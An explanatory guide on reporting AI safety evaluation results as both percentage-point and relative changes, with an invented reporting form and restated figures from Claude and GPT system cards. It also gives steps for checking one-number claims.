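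*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the standard, explains that relative effects usually carry over to other settings better than absolute effects, but on their own can lead readers to overestimate an effect on a rare outcome. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* illustrates this with breast screening, where the same data can be described as "reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%" or as one fewer death per 1,000 women.

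Reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trial reports follow this advice, according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, which found 8%, suggests that journals should either enforce the advice or relax it, given how few reports follow it. It argues that readers can learn everything from the rate in each group and one measure of the effect, without a second formal test.

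A reader can calculate the relative and absolute changes from the two models' rates, but can't reconstruct the intervals from those rates when both models answer the same prompts or when the prompts come in families. A developer should therefore publish both intervals and decide in advance which measure the conclusion rests on. The other measure is then descriptive and needs no test of its own.

### A reporting form

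The form below covers what a reader needs to check a comparison. The entries describe an invented test of two versions of a chatbot.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Versions 1 and 2, both with reasoning on and without separate safety filters |
| Prompts | 12,000 user messages about self-harm, drawn at random from one month's traffic, at most one per user; the same messages for both versions |
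| Responses | One per prompt, all graded |
| Harmful, version 1 | 180 of 12,000 (1.50%) |
| Harmful, version 2 | 108 of 12,000 (0.90%) |
| Prompt by prompt | 110 failures fixed, 38 new failures, 70 failures in both versions |
| Risk difference | 0.60 percentage points (95% interval 0.40 to 0.80) |
| Risk ratio | 0.60 (0.51 to 0.71), a relative reduction of 40% (29% to 49%) |
| Grader | A model flagged 252 and 187 responses; people who did not know which version wrote them confirmed 180 and 108 |
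| Missed harms | The grader caught 92 of 100 known harmful responses from version 1 and 91 of 100 from version 2; rates not corrected for misses |
| Changes since the last report | New grader; version 1 regraded |
| Use | About 20,000 such messages a week (plausible range 12,000 to 32,000), so about 120 fewer harmful responses a week (72 to 192) |

The intervals use the prompt-by-prompt row. If either count were zero, the developer would need one of the methods for zero counts instead.

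The grader rows matter as much as the headline result. Without human review, the developer would have reported a fall from 252 to 187, a relative reduction of 26% instead of 40%. The check for missed harms is weaker because it used only 100 known cases per version. It can't rule out that the grader catches 92% of harms from version 1 but only 84% from version 2, which would raise the risk ratio from 0.60 to about 0.66.

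The last row is valid only because the prompts are a random sample of real messages. For a test built from deliberately hard prompts, the developer should give the number of messages and leave out the number of harmful responses prevented. The range of 72 to 192 reflects only uncertainty about the number of messages, and uncertainty in the test result would widen it.

A summary can give the result in one sentence: "On 12,000 real messages about self-harm, version 2 responded harmfully to 0.9% and version 1 to 1.5%, a fall of 0.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 0.8), or 40% (29% to 49%)." If there is room for only a few words, "from 1.5% to 0.9%" is best, because readers can work out both the absolute and the relative change from it.

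The result of a clinical trial can be worded very similarly. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* gives a model sentence about two stomach-acid drugs, with 2,459 deaths among 13,415 patients on one and 2,333 among 13,356 on the other. A reader can calculate from these counts that the difference is 0.86 percentage points. The sentence reports 0.93, presumably because the trial's analysis adjusted for differences between hospitals.

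### Published results, restated both ways

Anthropic usually reports harmless rates, so readers have to subtract them from 100% to get failure rates. The table does this for several comparisons and adds one from OpenAI.

| Old → new model, test | Failure rate | Change in points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 → Opus 4.1, harmful requests | 2.73% → 1.24% | 1.49 lower | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview, harmful requests | 0.73% → 2.16% | 1.43 higher | 2.96 |
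| The same two models, harder requests | 0.81% → 0.86% | 0.05 higher | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 → Opus 5.5, disordered eating | 3.11% → 4.36% | 1.25 higher | 1.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Haiku 5.5, harmful coding requests | 33.4% → 15.7% | 17.7 lower | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking → GPT-5.5, one unspecified test | 0.2% → 3.7% | 3.5 higher | about 18 |

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives harmless rates of 97.84% for that model and 99.27% for Opus 4.6, and describes the new model as 1.4 percentage points worse. It would have been equally correct to write that its failure rate was nearly three times that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* contains almost the reverse case, a gain of 1.49 percentage points that cut failures by 55%.

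Anthropic attributes the 1.4-point gap almost entirely to a newly added category on illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. A reader given only the 1.4 points or the tripling would not know this. Because the gap in that category is over 20 points, it can account for the overall gap only if the category makes up about 7% of the test or less. More drug prompts would have widened the overall gap. On the harder test, which has no such prompts, the two models fail at nearly the same rate.

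The ratio also varies by language. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the failure rate rose from 1.63% to 2.36% on English requests, a factor of 1.4, and from 0.29% to 2.10% on Arabic requests, a factor of 7. Anthropic notes only minimal differences between languages for Mythos Preview, which fits that model's similar rates in English and Arabic.

The same card reports that unnecessary refusals fell from 0.71% of harmless requests to 0.06%. The rise in harmful responses (1.43 percentage points) is more than twice the fall in refusals (0.65 percentage points). The improvement looks larger than the deterioration when both are expressed as ratios, because harmful responses tripled while refusals fell to about a twelfth of their earlier rate. Neither comparison shows whether the trade was worthwhile.

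Anthropic discloses much of what a reader needs here, including the changes to the test set and to one of the graders, and warns that results for older models may differ from those in earlier cards. It gives a margin of error for each overall rate, but no counts of harmful responses and no interval for the difference or the ratio. A reader can estimate these by assuming that the margins are 95% intervals and the responses are independent. There would then be roughly 56,000 responses per model, about 1,200 of them harmful for Mythos Preview and 400 for Opus 4.6, and the intervals would be 1.29 to 1.57 percentage points for the difference and 2.7 to 3.3 for the ratio. If the prompts in the seven test languages are translations of one another, the true intervals are wider.

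Anthropic's (2026) Transparency Hub summaries of more recent Claude models vary in how much they disclose. For disordered eating, the harmless rate of Opus 5.5 was "slightly below" that of Opus 5, at 95.64% against 96.89%. The failure rate therefore rose by 40%, from 3.11% to 4.36%, and the summary gives neither counts nor an interval for this increase.

The summary for Claude Fable 5.1 is better. In a test of attacks on computer use, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5. Anthropic could have claimed a 60% reduction but called the difference indistinguishable from noise. An exact test supports that reading (P = 0.45), with an interval for the ratio from 0.04 to 2.4. The attempts also came from only 14 scenarios, which weakens the evidence further. Against the older Fable 5, 70 of 2,800 attempts (2.5%) succeeded. The reduction from that rate is 97%,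 which is far too large to be chance if the attempts are anywhere near independent.

The summary for Haiku 5.5 gives the size of the test, so readers can calculate the counts. Anthropic ran 61 harmful coding requests ten times each, for 610 runs per model. The old model refused 66.6% of the time and the new one 84.3%, which correspond to 204 and 96 failures to refuse. If all 610 runs per model were independent, the interval for the difference would be 13 to 22 points. If all ten runs of a request always ended the same way, it would be about 3 to 33 points. The correct interval has a width somewhere between these two.

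Another result fails a similar check. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of 112 harmful computer-use tasks, but 92 refusals would be 82.1% and 93 would be 83.0%, so the denominator was not 112. Some tasks may have run more than once or dropped out of the count. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi reports that scores on one of OpenAI's tests fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, and objects that OpenAI does not describe exactly what it measured. Failures rose about eighteenfold, but a score of 99.8% could be anything from 99.75% to 99.85%, so the factor could be anywhere from 15 to 25 from rounding alone. The rise of 3.5 percentage points is much less sensitive to rounding. The commentary does not give the number of prompts, so neither figure can be given an interval. It also reports 97.1% for the earlier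 GPT-5.2 Thinking. Compared with that model, failures rose by only about a quarter, so the eighteenfold ratio depends largely on using GPT-5.4 as the baseline.

### Checking a claim that gives one number

How much a reader can work out depends on what else the developer has published. The table uses the invented comparison from the reporting form.

| Published | What follows | What stays unknown |
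|---|---|---|
| "Cut by 40%" | The fall was at most 40 points | Both rates |
| "Down by 0.6 points" | The old rate was at least 0.6% | Both rates, and whether the reduction was 1% or 100% |
| "Cut by 40%, or 0.6 points" | Old rate about 1.5% (0.6 ÷ 0.4), new rate about 0.9% | Size of the test |
| "Cut by 40% to 0.9%" | Old rate 1.5% (0.9 ÷ 0.6), fall of 0.6 points | Size of the test |
| Two rates with margins of error | Both measures, rough intervals, rough size of the test | Effect of related prompts |
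| Four counts | Both measures, and intervals if responses are independent | Number of failures fixed and added |

None of these rows reveals the grader's error rates or the failure rate in real use. A reader can proceed as follows.

1. Establish what the number counts. It may refer to harmful or harmless responses, to single responses or whole conversations, and to percent or percentage points.
2. Find both rates in the same document. An older report may have used different prompts or a different grader. Rates rounded to whole percentages give only a rough ratio: when Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of election conversations, up from 93%, failures fell by anything from 77% to 93%.
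3. Estimate the size of the test. For a rate *p* with a 95% margin of error *m*, both written as decimals, the number of responses is about 3.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ m². If the developer states the number of responses, multiply it by the rate and see whether the result is close to a whole number.
4. Look for differences between the two runs, such as added categories, a new grader, safety filters or a change in reasoning mode. These often appear only in notes below a table.
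5. Ask the developer for the four counts first. After those, the most useful items are the prompt-by-prompt results, human checks of each model's flagged and unflagged responses, and an estimate of how many such requests the model receives.

Developers sometimes report a reduction without supplying the rates, as OpenAI did for sensitive conversations. The executive summary of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 card is vaguer still, reporting "fewer failed and borderline responses" on election integrity without a figure. Someone citing a "cut by 40%" given without rates should attribute it to the developer, name the test if possible, and say that the starting rate is undisclosed. They should not convert it into a number of harms prevented or compare it with another company's percentage.
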